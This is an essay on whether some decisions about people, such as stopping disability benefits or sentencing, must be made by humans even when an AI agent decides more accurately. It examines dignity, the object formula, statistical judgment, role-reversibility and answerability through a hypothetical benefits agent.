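# Non-delegable decisions and the dignity argument against autonomous AI agents

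## What is a non-delegable decision?

A non-delegable decision is one that, on moral grounds, a human must make even if a machine would make it as well or better. The usual candidates are decisions about a particular person who has a great deal to lose, such as sentencing them to prison, refusing to pay for life-saving treatment, or ending their disability income. Philosophers, lawyers, religious leaders and some computer scientists have defended versions of the idea since at least the 1970s, and it has become more pressing as governments and companies hand such decisions to artificial intelligence.

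The law has a narrower notion, the reserved decision, which only a human may make under a law, a court ruling or an institution's rules. Reserved decisions and non-delegable ones don't always coincide, since a legislature may reserve a trivial decision out of habit and leave a grave one open to machines. The philosopher Susienka distinguishes the two in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), which asks whether people have a moral right to a human decision and leaves aside whether any existing law grants one.

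Defenders of the moral idea rely mainly on the dignity argument, which holds that letting a machine decide certain matters about a person fails to respect that person's worth, whatever the result. Critics respond with the outcome objection, which holds that insisting on a human decision-maker puts form ahead of results and so harms people.

### The benefits case

In a hypothetical case, a city gives its disability-benefit reassessments to an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps and takes actions through software or machines. The agent handles 10,000 claims a year. It gathers the evidence, decides, stops payments and writes the letters, and no officer approves the individual steps. The agent errs in 3% of cases and human officers err in 8%, so it makes about 500 fewer wrong decisions a year than they would.

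Suppose the agent correctly stops one claimant's payments. Her condition has improved, so she no longer qualifies under the rules, and an experienced officer with the same file would also have stopped the money. Most complaints about automated government don't apply to her case because they concern mistakes. Someone who believes in non-delegable decisions may still think the city has wronged her.

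The claim is that for some decisions about a person, but not all, greater machine accuracy does not make delegation permissible. Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, compares a cancer diagnosis with a criminal sentence. Accuracy may be all that anyone cares about in a diagnosis, and a patient has little reason to mind whether a doctor or a program produced it. In sentencing, he thinks, using a robot judge would sacrifice the reciprocity among fellow citizens that the rule of law involves, even if the robot were less biased and more consistent than a human judge. The benefits case falls between these examples, because whether a claimant can climb stairs is a question of fact, much like a diagnosis, but stopping her income is an exercise of public power over her, which looks more like sentencing.

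### Accuracy, bias and liability

People often confuse this claim with three others, one of which is that machines are not yet accurate enough. That objection is often true, but it stops applying once machines become accurate enough, as they already have in the benefits case.

Another objection to delegating decisions to machines is that they are biased. Susienka's main example is COMPAS, a program that scores how likely an offender is to commit another crime. It produced more false positives for black people and more false negatives for white people, though its owner, Equivant, rejects many of the criticisms. Susienka doubts that better engineering could make a system value-free, because people choose the labels, the cut-offs and which errors to tolerate. A bank, for instance, may tune a credit model to avoid bad loans even if that means turning away sound borrowers. Her dignity claim does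 not depend on this doubt, because she maintains that the threat to dignity would remain even if human experts agreed that the machine had decided correctly.

The last of the three is that nobody can be held liable. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when a machine causes harm and no human can fairly be held responsible. The city could largely close that gap by naming an official who answers in court for the agent's errors and setting aside money for compensation. Neither step would help the claimant whose payments the agent rightly stopped, since she has no error to sue over. Susienka makes the same distinction. She is concerned with the gap that opens when a doctor or a judge, who already has duties to a particular person, does not take up the decision about that person. This gap exists even when the decision is correct.

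Liability also differs from answerability. A person is answerable for an action if others can demand that they give and defend their reasons for it. When the claimant writes to ask why her money has stopped, she is making a claim on someone she expects to understand it and respond, which philosophers call moral address. The city could pay full compensation for every mistake and still have nobody who could understand her claim and respond to it.

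In debates about real systems, people tend to raise all of these complaints together, and often the same person raises several. A rough test for separating them is whether a person would still object if the agent made no errors, since there would then be none to fall unfairly on one group or to compensate anyone for. Anyone who would withdraw the objection did not believe the decision was non-delegable.

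### Advising, deciding and acting

How much a city delegates to a machine depends on the machine's role. A machine that advises might summarise the medical evidence and suggest an outcome, leaving an officer to decide. A machine can also decide subject to an officer's review, so that its decision stands unless somebody changes it. The agent in the benefits case also acts on its decision. A mistaken recommendation has no effect until someone reads it, but by the time anyone reads the agent's decision, the claimant may already have missed her rent. Worries like this have led some researchers to propose that nobody build fully autonomous agents.

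The view appears to let an AI advise on a non-delegable decision but not make it. However, advice can become the decision without anyone intending it. An officer who approves every suggestion a machine makes, for example, is the decision-maker in little more than name. Susienka observes that COMPAS was never meant to be used alone but frequently has been. This is partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

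Two terms distinguish meaningful human involvement in a decision from nominal involvement. Data-protection law calls a decision "solely automated" if it is reached without meaningful human involvement. Writers on weapons and on AI more generally use the term "meaningful human control", which requires that human reasons and understanding shape what a system does, in addition to a formal power to approve or stop it. The idea predates both terms. In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, the Stanford computer scientist Buchanan (1976) drew from the book a test for a competent manager, who must understand the basis for a program's decisions and remain able and willing to override them.

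### Weizenbaum's early version

The book under review is the best-known early statement of the view by a computer scientist. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote it, fled Nazi Germany with his parents at 13 and later taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations. With a script called DOCTOR, it used simple pattern-matching to imitate a psychotherapist, mostly by turning the user's own words back into questions. Berry recounts in *The Limits of Computation* (2023) that Weizenbaum was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with such a simple program.

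In a passage that Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) reproduces, Weizenbaum allows that engineers could build a system to interview psychiatric outpatients and print out their profiles with charts and commentary, but asks whether it is appropriate to delegate such a human function to a machine. Most of his colleagues had passed over this question. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he answers that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and may sometimes reach "correct" ones, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He concludes that they ought not to be given such tasks. Berry's *Judging Computation* (2024) quotes the rest of the passage, where Weizenbaum insists that the issue is ethical rather than technical and that one can state the limits of computers only "in terms of oughts".

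In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) confirmed that the existence of tasks computers should not do was "genuinely a main point of the book". He had argued that a computer does not grow up and live as a human does, so its intelligence must remain alien to ours across a certain range of human affairs. McCarthy, a founder of AI research, had read him as predicting that computers would never be clever enough, but Weizenbaum pointed out that he had set no bound on how intelligent a computer might become.

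McCarthy could not see what would be wrong with machine psychotherapy if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy "cures" certain disorders too, and asked what patients lost by it. He thought nobody should lead a patient to regard himself as a mere object, and he feared that therapy by computer would necessarily do so. This reply is weaker than it first appears, because whether patients come to see themselves as objects is a question about effects, and evidence could prove him wrong. He also said that we should not give computers tasks demanding wisdom, since we do not now know how to make them wise, which in principle allows for delegating those tasks if we learn how. Only his claim about unacceptable bases would hold however well the machine performed, and he explained it less fully than a reader would like.

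Buchanan tried to supply the missing structure by setting the book out as an argument with two premises. The first is that it is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons. The second is that computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must leave out whatever no language can describe. The supposed conclusion is that computers should not deal with matters that call for understanding and empathy. Buchanan thought the idea of a whole person was far less simple than Weizenbaum supposed. Sometimes we want institutions to treat us as anonymous, as when we vote. The same is true of much welfare administration, where a claimant may be glad that the officer knows nothing about her politics or her family. Buchanan also warned that the argument, taken to an extreme, would imply that the worst human decision-maker is better than the best possible program. This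 is an early form of the outcome objection.

### Which kind of dignity?

More recent writers tend to speak of dignity where Weizenbaum spoke of whole persons, but "dignity" is not necessarily clearer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dignity*, the English word usually meant rank or elevation until about 1830–1850. By 1948, when the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, it normally meant an unearned worth that all people share. Rao (2011), in *Three Concepts of Dignity in Constitutional Law*, found that constitutional courts use several conceptions of dignity while often implying that there is only one.

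Dignity has three senses that should be kept separate when discussing decisions by machines. The first is inherent worth, which every human being has equally and nobody can earn or lose. The best-known sources of this idea are Immanuel Kant's philosophy and the Christian teaching that God made humans in his image.

Dignity as social status is a person's standing in the eyes of others, and it can rise and fall. Stahl, Schroeder and Rodrigues (2023), in *Dignity*, discuss the case of Ibrahim Diallo, whom an automated system dismissed from his job in Los Angeles in 2017. His access card stopped working, the system sent out a stream of orders, and security staff walked him out of the building "like a thief". His manager took three weeks to find the cause, which was that a departed employee had failed to give an approval. On their analysis, Diallo lost this second kind of dignity, but they doubt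 that the word adds much, since nobody defends treating a blameless employee that way. His case is also of limited use to the dignity argument because the system dismissed him by mistake.

The remaining sense of dignity is a life fit for a person. Susienka takes it from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who defines such a life as one in which people can develop the central capabilities that let them flourish. A disability income affects whether a claimant can do this. But a claimant who wrongly loses her income is just as badly off when a human made the error, and the city's agent makes fewer errors. If dignity meant only this, it would be a reason to use the agent in the benefits case.

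So the dignity argument has to rest on inherent worth, but if nothing can take this worth away, it is unclear how an AI agent could damage it. Rueda, Ausín and colleagues (2025) raise this problem in *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics*. They then offer a charitable reading, that people who complain of a violation probably mean that someone was treated as if they had no such worth. The dignity argument needs this reading. The claimant's worth is intact, and the complaint is about how the city has treated her. Stephen Darwall calls what she is owed recognition respect, the respect due to anyone simply for being a person, as distinct from esteem for merit.

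Rueda and colleagues remain suspicious because they find that "dignity" often works as a slansogan or stands in for more definite concerns, such as equality, autonomy or the avoidance of harm. Lamberton, Ruster and colleagues (2025), in *Dignity, properly used, could be a useful construct in AI ethics*, reply that speakers should specify which type of dignity they mean, and whether they are concerned with the respect an actor shows or with how the recipient feels. In those terms, the dignity argument concerns inherent worth and the respect the city shows. So a claimant who likes the agent's prompt and courteous letter, or never learns that no human read her file, could have the same complaint as one who is furious.

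### How strong is the claim?

People who agree on all of this may still disagree about how much weight to give it. The strongest version of the view is an absolute ban, under which the city may not use the agent for these decisions even if it never errs. Weizenbaum seems to take this position when he writes about judges and psychiatrists. The ban is simple to state, but it is the version most vulnerable to the outcome objection, because it harms claimants whose cases a human officer gets wrong and the agent would have got right.

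A more moderate version treats the need for a human decision as a strong reason that other reasons can outweigh. Susienka's conclusion is close to this. She accepts that handing a decision to AI may sometimes be the best option, all things considered, and asks those who do it to be honest about the compromise and try to limit the damage. On this version, a large enough gain in accuracy could justify using AI, but the reason for a human decision would still apply. A city that was justified in using the agent might therefore still owe its claimants something in return, perhaps a meeting with an officer before the payments stop.

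The view can also be framed as a right to a human decision that the person may waive. The city would have to offer a human decision, but each claimant could choose the agent instead. Some would have good reason to. Susienka mentions people who have faced a pattern of biased treatment and might prefer an AI judge, and she does not want to stand in their way. Whether claimants have a real choice depends largely on the terms of the offer. If the agent replies in a day and the wait for an officer is nine months, a claimant with rent to pay has not really chosen. Susienka also holds that handing over such decisions degrades the people who used to make them. A claimant can give up her own right to a human decision, but it is hard to see how she could waive a loss that falls on the officers.

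## Why might a correct machine decision still wrong someone?

The claimant in the benefits case no longer qualified for the income she lost, so if the city wronged her, the wrong must lie in how it reached the decision. Philosophers and lawyers have proposed four possible wrongs: the city treated her as an object, it left nobody to take the decision seriously as a decision about her, it judged her by statistics about other people, or it gave the decision to a judge that could never be in her position. Some of these arguments can succeed even if others fail.

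### Treating a person as an object

Kant held that we must treat other people "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". German constitutional law has a related rule, the object formula, which forbids the state to turn a human being into a mere object of its actions. Orwat (2024), in *Algorithmic Discrimination From the Perspective of Human Dignity*, cites a 1969 ruling on a government survey, in which the judges held that the state may not compulsorily catalogue someone's whole personality as if taking an inventory of a thing. Applied to machines, the argument runs:

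1. The state must never treat a person as a mere object.
2. If the state lets a machine decide a grave matter about a person, it treats that person as a mere object.
3. So the state must never let a machine decide a grave matter about a person, however good the decision.

The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* is the clearest example of how strict the ban on treating people as objects can be. It concerned an aviation security law that parliament passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and a 2003 incident in which a man in a hijacked light aircraft threatened to crash into the European Central Bank in Frankfurt. The law let the armed forces shoot down an aircraft if someone was about to use it to kill people and nothing else could prevent this. Six people, who argued that they flew often enough for the law to affect them, complained that it allowed the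 state to kill the victims of a crime.

The court struck the provision down on two grounds. One was that the constitution does not let the armed forces use military weapons in disaster relief. The other was that the provision violated the dignity of passengers on a hijacked plane, who cannot escape and whom the state would be killing "as a means to save others". The court rejected the argument that people consent to this when they board a plane. It also rejected the argument that the passengers are doomed anyway, since a life has the same protection however little of it remains. It accepted that the state has a duty to protect the people on the ground, but only by means the constitution allows. The court did not weigh the number of passengers against the number of people on the ground, so its reasoning would be the same with 100 passengers on the plane and 5,000 people in the tower.

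By contrast, the court found that shooting down a plane with only attackers on board would not violate their dignity, because it would hold them responsible for the consequences of their own free choices.

This ruling gives opponents of machine decisions less support than they might hope. Under the law, only the defence minister, or a minister standing in, could give the order to fire. A human would have made the decision, very likely in anguish, and the court still found that the passengers would be mere objects. They would have been objects because of what the state was going to do to them and why. The city, by contrast, stops the claimant's payments because of a fact about her, under a rule that applies to everyone, and does not sacrifice her for anyone else's sake.

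The ruling is also hard to apply to the 500 wrong decisions a year that the agent avoids. The hijackers would have killed the people in the tower, so by holding its fire the state would have failed to prevent a wrong by others. If the city keeps its human officers, however, it commits the extra errors itself, and the claimants who suffer them have as much dignity as those who prefer a human officer.

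Orwat sets out two tests, proposed by interpreters of Kant, for when someone uses another person merely as a means. According to Peter Schaber, we do so if the person could not reasonably consent to the treatment. Christine Korsgaard asks whether the person has had a chance to choose, which coercion and deception both remove. Under Schaber's test, the claimant could reasonably consent in advance to a system that makes fewer mistakes. Under Korsgaard's, she would have a complaint if the agent signed its letters with the name of an invented officer. She had no choice about dealing with the agent, but she would have had no choice about dealing with a human officer either.

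German lawyers disagree about whether a machine decision turns a person into an object. Orwat reports that Dammann and Simitis, in a 1997 commentary on European data-protection rules, thought it did when a computer alone assessed someone's personality from stored data. Martini and Nink argued in 2017 that analysing someone's data does not by itself deny that she is a subject. In their view, the problem arises when a program's decision harms her and she has no adequate way to defend herself. To give her one, the city would have to tell her that a machine made the decision, explain the main reasons if she asks, and let her present her side and obtain a review.

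Martini and Nink seem to have the stronger argument. A speed camera reduces a driver to a measurement, but few people think it degrades her if she can contest the fine. If they are right, the object formula gives the claimant a right to respond, but it does not show that only a human may decide. Whether a machine could properly receive her response is a question about answerability.

### Bearing the moral weight

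Susienka is less concerned with how the state uses people than with what particular people, such as a judge and a defendant, owe one another. Her argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A person facing a life-changing decision deserves recognition respect from whoever has the duty to decide.
2. Showing that respect requires a moral agent to "bear the moral weight", which means endorsing the decision for this particular person with an awareness of what it will do to her life.
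3. A machine cannot do this, and a human who only reports the machine's output does not do it.
4. So a person whose case a machine decides does not get the respect she deserves, even if the decision is correct.

Suppose two judges each correctly sentence a man to life in prison. One has thought hard about what the sentence will mean for him. The other made up her mind before he came in and spends the hearing planning a holiday. Many people would say that the second judge has wronged him, even though he will serve the same sentence and may never find out. That reaction supports Susienka's claim that people can owe each other more than a correct decision. Something similar happens when a doctor passes on a program's recommended treatment plan without asking herself whether she accepts it for this patient.

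Susienka thinks AI courts would fail to give defendants recognition, even though treating every defendant in the same way might seem to treat them as equals. A defendant needs the judge to see him as a human being of equal worth who is in a vulnerable position, and identical processing does not provide this.

The claim that machines cannot bear the weight is easier to attack. Susienka argues that AI has no self-consciousness or emotions and does not share the vulnerability that makes compassion possible. She anticipates the objection that she has simply assumed an AI is the wrong kind of agent, and replies that even an AI able to bear the weight would lack the obligations humans have to one another. This reply is not convincing on its own. A judge has no special relationship with any defendant until she takes up her post, and it is unclear why a machine with all the relevant capacities could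 not acquire duties in the same way. Susienka's argument therefore depends mostly on what machines are like, and she would have to revisit it if they changed a great deal.

Her argument still allows a machine to advise. If an officer reads the agent's analysis of the claimant's file, considers whether she accepts it in this woman's case, and signs, the officer appears to have borne the weight of the decision, even though a machine did most of the reasoning.

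The moral weight of judging has shaped the rules of some courts as well as the judge's state of mind. Cobb County Courier's *AI is showing up in court cases* describes research by the legal scholar James Whitman on the standard of proof "beyond a reasonable doubt". Whitman traces the standard to the Middle Ages, when Christian jurors were afraid to judge and punish because they believed those tasks belonged to God. By the 1700s, courts had adopted the phrase to acknowledge this hesitation. A programmer could give a machine an equally cautious threshold without giving it any hesitation, so the history does not prove that only humans can apply the standard. But courts adopted the standard because jurors were uneasy, and they would not have had that reason if the jurors had been machines.

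### Judged by people like you

A further complaint concerns the evidence. Susienka objects that an AI would judge her by her zip code, her parents' actions or the statistical likelihood that she would never recover. She thinks she deserves "a judgment about my case, not a report about people like me". As an argument:

1. A person deserves a decision about her own case.
2. A machine decides by applying patterns that it found in data about other people.
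3. So a machine's decision treats her as one of a kind instead of as an individual.

Susienka adds that probability "tells us nothing about any individual case", which is too strong. A doctor who tells a patient that her chance of recovery is good relies on what happened to other patients, and we would think the doctor negligent for ignoring that evidence.

The legal scholar Huq's main reply, in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), is that humans generalise too. Huq draws on Frederick Schauer's 2003 book *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* for the point that even good judgment often rests on sound generalisations. Legislators rely on evidence about whole populations when they require seat belts or vaccinations. An employer who sets an age limit for pilots uses age instead of testing whether each pilot can still fly. An officer who has handled hundreds of back injuries uses that experience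 as a kind of informal statistics when she expects the next one to heal in about the usual time.

Huq also questions the assumption that the human looks at the individual while the machine looks only at the population. The work need not divide this way. In the benefits case, the agent gathers the claimant's own medical evidence and may read every page of it, while a hurried officer may skip the consultant's letter and decide by what usually happens in similar cases.

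This does not answer the complaint, because evidence about a particular case differs from evidence about how often something happens. In an example Huq adapts from the philosopher Martin Smith, Huq's laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. While he is out, a friend walks past, looks at the screen and believes it is blue. Huq believes the same because he knows the odds. If the screen was not blue, Huq can put his mistake down to bad luck, but his friend may have a problem with her eyesight, because her belief depended on what the screen was showing. Huq would have believed it was blue whatever it showed.

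A benefits system can rely on group statistics or on evidence about the individual claimant. Suppose that 90% of people with a claimant's condition recover within two years, and the agent stops her payments after two years for that reason alone. The decision is correct because she has recovered, but the agent would have made the same decision if she were still ill. If it had relied on her latest scans instead, scans showing that she was still ill would have led it to continue her payments.

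Huq thinks this difference matters mainly for deterrence, because people have less reason to behave well if the state punishes them on evidence that their behaviour does not affect. He argues that deterrence is the state's interest, so it cannot give an individual a right to a human decision. He seems to dismiss the individual's interest too quickly, because the claimant has her own reason to object to a decision that no fact about her health could have changed, whether or not it deters anyone. But she would have the same reason to object if an officer applied the two-year rule, and she would not have it if an agent read her scans.

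Orwat summarises the philosopher Benjamin Eidelson's more exact account of what it takes to treat someone as an individual. The decision-maker must give proper weight to evidence of how the person has used her autonomy to shape her life, if that evidence is relevant and reasonably available, and must not disparage her ability to make her own choices. An agent or a human officer could fail on both counts by predicting that the claimant would never work again because her neighbours rarely do, and ignoring the retraining course she had just finished. Eidelson's conditions concern how to decide about people, and a machine might meet them at least as often as a tired human does.

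Orwat points out that people sorted by a machine-learning system usually cannot understand the categories it uses, and that the data behind those categories may come from groups that do not include them. In this respect machines tend to be worse than a public rule such as an age limit for pilots, who can read the rule, dispute the science behind it and campaign to change it. This is a good reason to refuse a decision from an obscure model, but it would not apply to a system with published and intelligible criteria.

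### Judgment by someone in the same position

Tasioulas claims more generally that we rightly care about how institutions reach decisions, as well as the outcomes. Part of his case is that many decisions have no single best answer. He criticises Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein for treating bail as essentially a prediction of whether the accused will abscond or reoffend. A judge may also need to consider how serious the charge is and how detention would affect the accused's dependants, and there may be several reasonable ways to balance these. If so, some of the variation between judges that reformers dismiss as "noise" is acceptable disagreement. This makes it harder to say that a machine decides better, since there may be no single right answer for it to reach more often.

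The point applies more to some parts of the benefits case than to others. There is probably a right answer about whether the claimant still meets the medical test, but there may not be one about how much notice she should get before the money stops.

Tasioulas thinks there can be a case for human authority even where one answer is correct. He asks how it would feel to live in a world where machines with no share in "human solidarity" make the judgments that affect our deepest interests. A feeling is not yet an argument, but the legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson had offered something more definite in 2019. Their idea, role-reversibility, is that those who judge should also be liable to judgment:

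1. In a democracy, people who exercise judgment over others should themselves be vulnerable to the same process and its effects.
2. An AI judge is not vulnerable in this way, since nobody can put it on trial or send it to prison.
3. So AI judges violate a democratic ideal, however well they judge.

In a later paper, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue that this is a reason to keep some decisions human even if machines become better "in every utilitarian sense". They regard mercy as central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate even in principle, and they argue that judges who could themselves be put on trial are more able to show it.

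The idea has some appeal in the benefits case, where the officer could be hurt in a car crash next month and need benefits herself. But human decision-makers often fail the test too. An immigration officer who is a citizen decides whether to deport people, but his own government cannot deport him. His decisions therefore violate the ideal if it requires a real chance of changing places. The ideal could instead require only that he be able to imagine being deported, but it would then concern his imagination rather than his position.

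Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) makes a different criticism in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*. He argues that role-reversibility is a formal ideal that serves more substantive ends, and that a legal system with AI judges might achieve those ends in another way. One of these ends is presumably to stop people from imposing burdens they will never have to bear. The city could pursue it by making the mayor and councillors use the same agent for their own claims, so that the people who chose the system would be exposed to it.

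That arrangement would not provide mercy. The city could instruct the agent to grant three more months of payments in cases of hardship, but a claimant who met the conditions would then be entitled to them, and granting someone what she is entitled to is not mercy. So Henderson and Brennan-Marquez may well be right that mercy is hard to automate. It is harder to show that its absence wrongs the claimant, because Tasioulas counts mercy among the values we have no right to. Their best answer is probably that she has no right to mercy but does have a right to a judge who is capable of it. This is plausible for a criminal sentence, where judges have traditionally had discretion to be lenient, but less plausible for a medical test that leaves the officer no discretion.

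### Is dignity too vague?

Some critics would reject all of these arguments because they rely on the concept of dignity. The bioethicist Ruth Macklin wrote in the British Medical Journal in 2003 that dignity is a useless concept in medical ethics and that people could drop it "without any loss of content". She thought it either restated more precise ideas, such as respect for persons, or served as a slogan. Her essay set off a long dispute, and *The death of dignity is greatly exaggerated* (2020) finds that some of the commentaries attacked a misreading of her claim.

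Five years after Macklin, the psychologist Steven Pinker attacked a report by the US President's Council on Bioethics in *The Stupidity of Dignity*, published in The New Republic. According to the magazine Commonweal, he charged that dignity is relative, fungible and sometimes harmful. By "fungible" he meant that people readily trade their dignity for other goods. He wanted bioethicists to rely on autonomy instead. Commonweal also reports that the theologian Paul Griffiths replied that autonomy is no simpler an idea than dignity. Griffiths's point is fair, but it shows only that both words are unclear.

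A better reply is to make the argument without the word "dignity". We can still say that no one with a duty to the claimant considered what the decision would do to her, or that the city would have stopped her money whatever her scans showed. If Macklin is right that dignity often just means respect for persons, the argument can be restated in those terms, because recognition respect is respect for persons. Pinker also held that respect for the person is what ultimately matters, and he mainly criticized dignity as an outward impression, which a dictator in a splendid uniform can give. German judges have also given the word a more definite meaning by applying it to surveys, surveillance and hijacked planes, much as courts elsewhere have done with "reasonable" and "negligent".

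Dropping the word "dignity" does make non-delegable decisions harder to defend, because a weak argument can gain support from a strong one when both are made in the name of dignity. Once defenders state each complaint separately, it becomes clear that the complaint about statistics is about evidence and the object formula is about the chance to respond. Only Susienka's argument and role-reversibility require something of the decision-maker.

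### Are human bureaucracies any better?

Another objection is that human institutions are impersonal too. The officer who stops the claimant's payments may never meet her and may spend six minutes on her file. Huq lists many official acts that come without stated reasons, from police stops in the street to the US Supreme Court's refusals to hear appeals. He also suggests that some people might gain dignity by dealing with a machine. Users of Woebot, a therapy program, find it easier to talk to because they "don't feel judged", and welfare claimants, who often face stigma, might feel the same relief.

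Defenders can accept that some human decisions are disrespectful. An officer who signs without reading has failed in a duty, so the claimant can complain about the officer and the city can correct the failure. If the agent makes the decision, no officer has neglected the claimant, because the city has abolished the duty to consider her. It would be odd if a city could avoid the charge of neglecting people by making nobody responsible for considering them.

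This answer works only where better human decisions are realistic. If the city will never pay for enough officers to read the files, the claimant loses little by dealing with the agent, and her case is less likely to be decided wrongly. Susienka's argument is therefore stronger for judges, who usually have to hear the defendant, than for a benefits office that has worked from forms for decades.

### Does disrespect depend on convention?

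Pinker notes that ideas of dignity "vary radically with the time, place, and beholder" (quoted in *Pinker on Dignity*, a critical 2008 blog post). Few people now feel insulted when a cash machine refuses them money, although a bank clerk once had to do it in person. Perhaps a letter from an AI agent seems disrespectful only because such letters are new.

The objection is serious for anyone who thinks a decision wrongs people through what it expresses. The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman, for instance, holds that discrimination is wrong when it expresses disregard for people's equal moral worth, and what an act expresses depends partly on how people in a society understand it. If everyone came to regard machine decisions as normal, the city's use of the agent might express nothing insulting.

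Susienka's argument is less vulnerable to changes in convention. Conventions determine how people show respect, whether by bowing, shaking hands or taking off their hats, but if nobody considered the claimant's case, that remains true whatever people have come to expect.

Even if people come to accept machine decisions, that may not prove the decisions were unobjectionable. The legal scholars Re and Solow-Niederman predict that AI adjudication will change what lawyers and the public value in a court. They expect its efficiency and at least apparent impartiality to encourage a move from "equitable justice", which relies on discretionary moral judgment, towards "codified justice", which favours standard rules. Tasioulas makes the related point that preferences in general can be adaptations to oppressive circumstances. If claimants in twenty years do not mind that a machine stopped their payments,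 this may be because the practice was never objectionable, or because they have given up expecting anyone to read their files.

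## Can a machine answer to the person it decides about?

If the object formula gives the claimant a right to respond to the city's decision, someone or something has to receive her response. The benefits agent can do this in one sense, since it reads her letters and writes back. Whether that is enough depends on what a complaint is. According to P. F. Strawson and Stephen Darwall, who were not writing about machines, complaining makes sense only if the recipient can understand the complaint, see it as a reason and act differently because of it.

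### What a complaint presupposes

*Freedom and Resentment* (Strawson, 1963) starts from the fact that we care a great deal about other people's attitudes towards us, not just what their actions do to us. A man who treads on your hand by accident may hurt you as much as one who does it out of contempt, but you will really resent only the second. Strawson grouped resentment with gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings, and philosophers now call this group the reactive attitudes.

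Some excuses, such as "he didn't know" or "he was pushed", show that resenting a person is out of place on this occasion, though we could still resent him on another. Others, such as "he's only a child", suggest that he is not a suitable target for resentment at all. We then tend to take what Strawson called the objective attitude, and see him as someone to manage, treat or train. We can talk to a person we see wholly in this way, and even negotiate with him, but Strawson thought we could only pretend to reason with him.

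A claimant who takes the objective attitude towards the benefits agent will try to find out which words on the form get the best result. People do this with human officers too, but they can also try reasoning with an officer. If the objective attitude is the only sensible one to take towards the agent, the claimant can't reason with it.

*Law and the Second-Person Standpoint* (Darwall, 2007), which summarises Darwall's book *The Second-Person Standpoint*, makes the point in terms of authority. If someone is standing on your foot, you might wince so that he sees you are in pain and wants the pain to stop. Your pain is then his reason to move, but anyone able to relieve it would have the same reason, and you need not address him at all. Or you might demand that he get off. He then has what Darwall calls a second-personal reason, which exists only because you have the authority to make the demand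 and he is accountable to you for complying.

Darwall also imagines a man who never steps on anyone's foot. He treats the rule against it as the weightiest possible reason, but denies that anyone has the standing to demand that he follow it. Darwall thinks this man does not respect other people as persons, even though he always follows the rule.

He is a good model for the benefits agent, which follows the rules more reliably than the officers do. If Darwall is right, reliable compliance is not enough for respect, which also requires accepting that the claimant may demand compliance. The city could program the agent to reopen a file whenever a claimant objects. This would look a little like accepting her authority, but a lift also comes when someone presses the button, and nobody thinks it has accepted a demand. Much of the disagreement about answerable machines is about what more a system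 would need.

### Causes, costs and reasons

When the claimant asks why her money stopped, she could be asking for a causal explanation. An engineer could provide one by tracing which entries in her file changed the output. But a causal explanation need not justify the decision. "The officer was tired" may fully explain a refusal without giving any reason in its favour.

The person affected could instead be asking who will pay if the decision was wrong, which is a question of liability. People are often legally liable whatever their reasons. In many places a dog's owner must compensate anyone the dog bites, even if the owner had no warning that it would bite. The owner can explain why she keeps a dog, but she can't defend the bite as something she judged to be right.

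Or she could be asking someone to defend the decision and withdraw it if the defence fails, which is a question of answerability. David Shoemaker's *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) separates answerability from two other kinds of responsibility. Roughly, an action is attributable to someone if it expresses their character or what they care about, and they are accountable for it if others may hold them to a demand, for instance by being angry with them. In his Tulane University profile, Shoemaker adds that each kind depends on a different capacity. Smith (2012), in a reply with the same title, defends a unified account, on which being responsible is being open to requests for justification.

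If Shoemaker is right, a machine might qualify for one kind of responsibility but not another. It might handle reasons well enough to be answerable in a minimal sense, even though anger at it would be misplaced. The claimant probably wants more than that, as a series of letters to the agent can illustrate.

### Three letters to the agent

The claimant asks in her first letter why her payments stopped. Few officers would answer as well as the agent does. It replies within a minute that a specialist's report from March records her walking 200 metres unaided, and that the rule sets the limit at 50. It also quotes the rule, offers a translation and answers her follow-up questions at midnight.

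But a true answer can still leave out something she needs to know. Suppose her savings are also above the limit. If the agent's letter mentions only her walking, she may spend months getting a new medical report and then lose again because of her savings.

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) measured how often language models make this mistake. It tested 20 models by asking them to explain refusals under seven encoded sets of rules, three of them for US food assistance, public housing and student aid. The rules determined each decision and the models only explained it, so a program could check exactly whether changing the facts cited in an explanation would reverse the outcome. In one case, a family was refused public housing because it had too many assets and owned a suitable home, either of which was disqualifying. Gemma-4-12B, a small model, correctly cited the assets but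 left out the home, so the family could have reduced its assets and still been refused.

Of 17,859 explanations that gave at least one true reason in full, 37% cited nothing the applicant could change to get a different decision. The strongest models passed this test in 92% to 99% of refusals that had several reasons, but averaged 84% when there were four or more independent ones. Asking for every applicable rule raised the pass rates of 14 weaker models by 14 to 61 percentage points, so this failure seems to be largely an engineering problem. Arunkumar V recommends building explanations from the decision rules and checking whether acting on them would change the decision. The study did not test human officers, who may well leave out reasons too.

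In her second letter, the claimant points out that the March report belongs to another patient with the same name. The agent checks the date of birth, agrees, finds her own scans and reconsiders. If the scans show that she still qualifies, it restores the payments. So it can change its decision in response to her, at least when her point is about the facts or the rule. Like most officers, it cannot make an exception that the city has not authorised.

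Now suppose the scans show that she no longer qualifies. She accepts this in her third letter, but asks how anyone could stop a sick woman's income the week before Christmas without calling her first. She already has all the information she needs, and she wants whoever did this to defend it or be sorry for it.

The agent can write an apology, quite possibly a moving one. But on Strawson's account, a person who asks for forgiveness admits that her attitude was open to resentment and gives that attitude up for the future. There is little reason to think that the agent had any attitude towards the claimant to give up. It may also handle its next case with no record of having apologised. The city could require a phone call before every stoppage, which would be a real improvement, but then people at the city, rather than the agent, would have taken up the claimant's complaint.

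### Do models give their real reasons?

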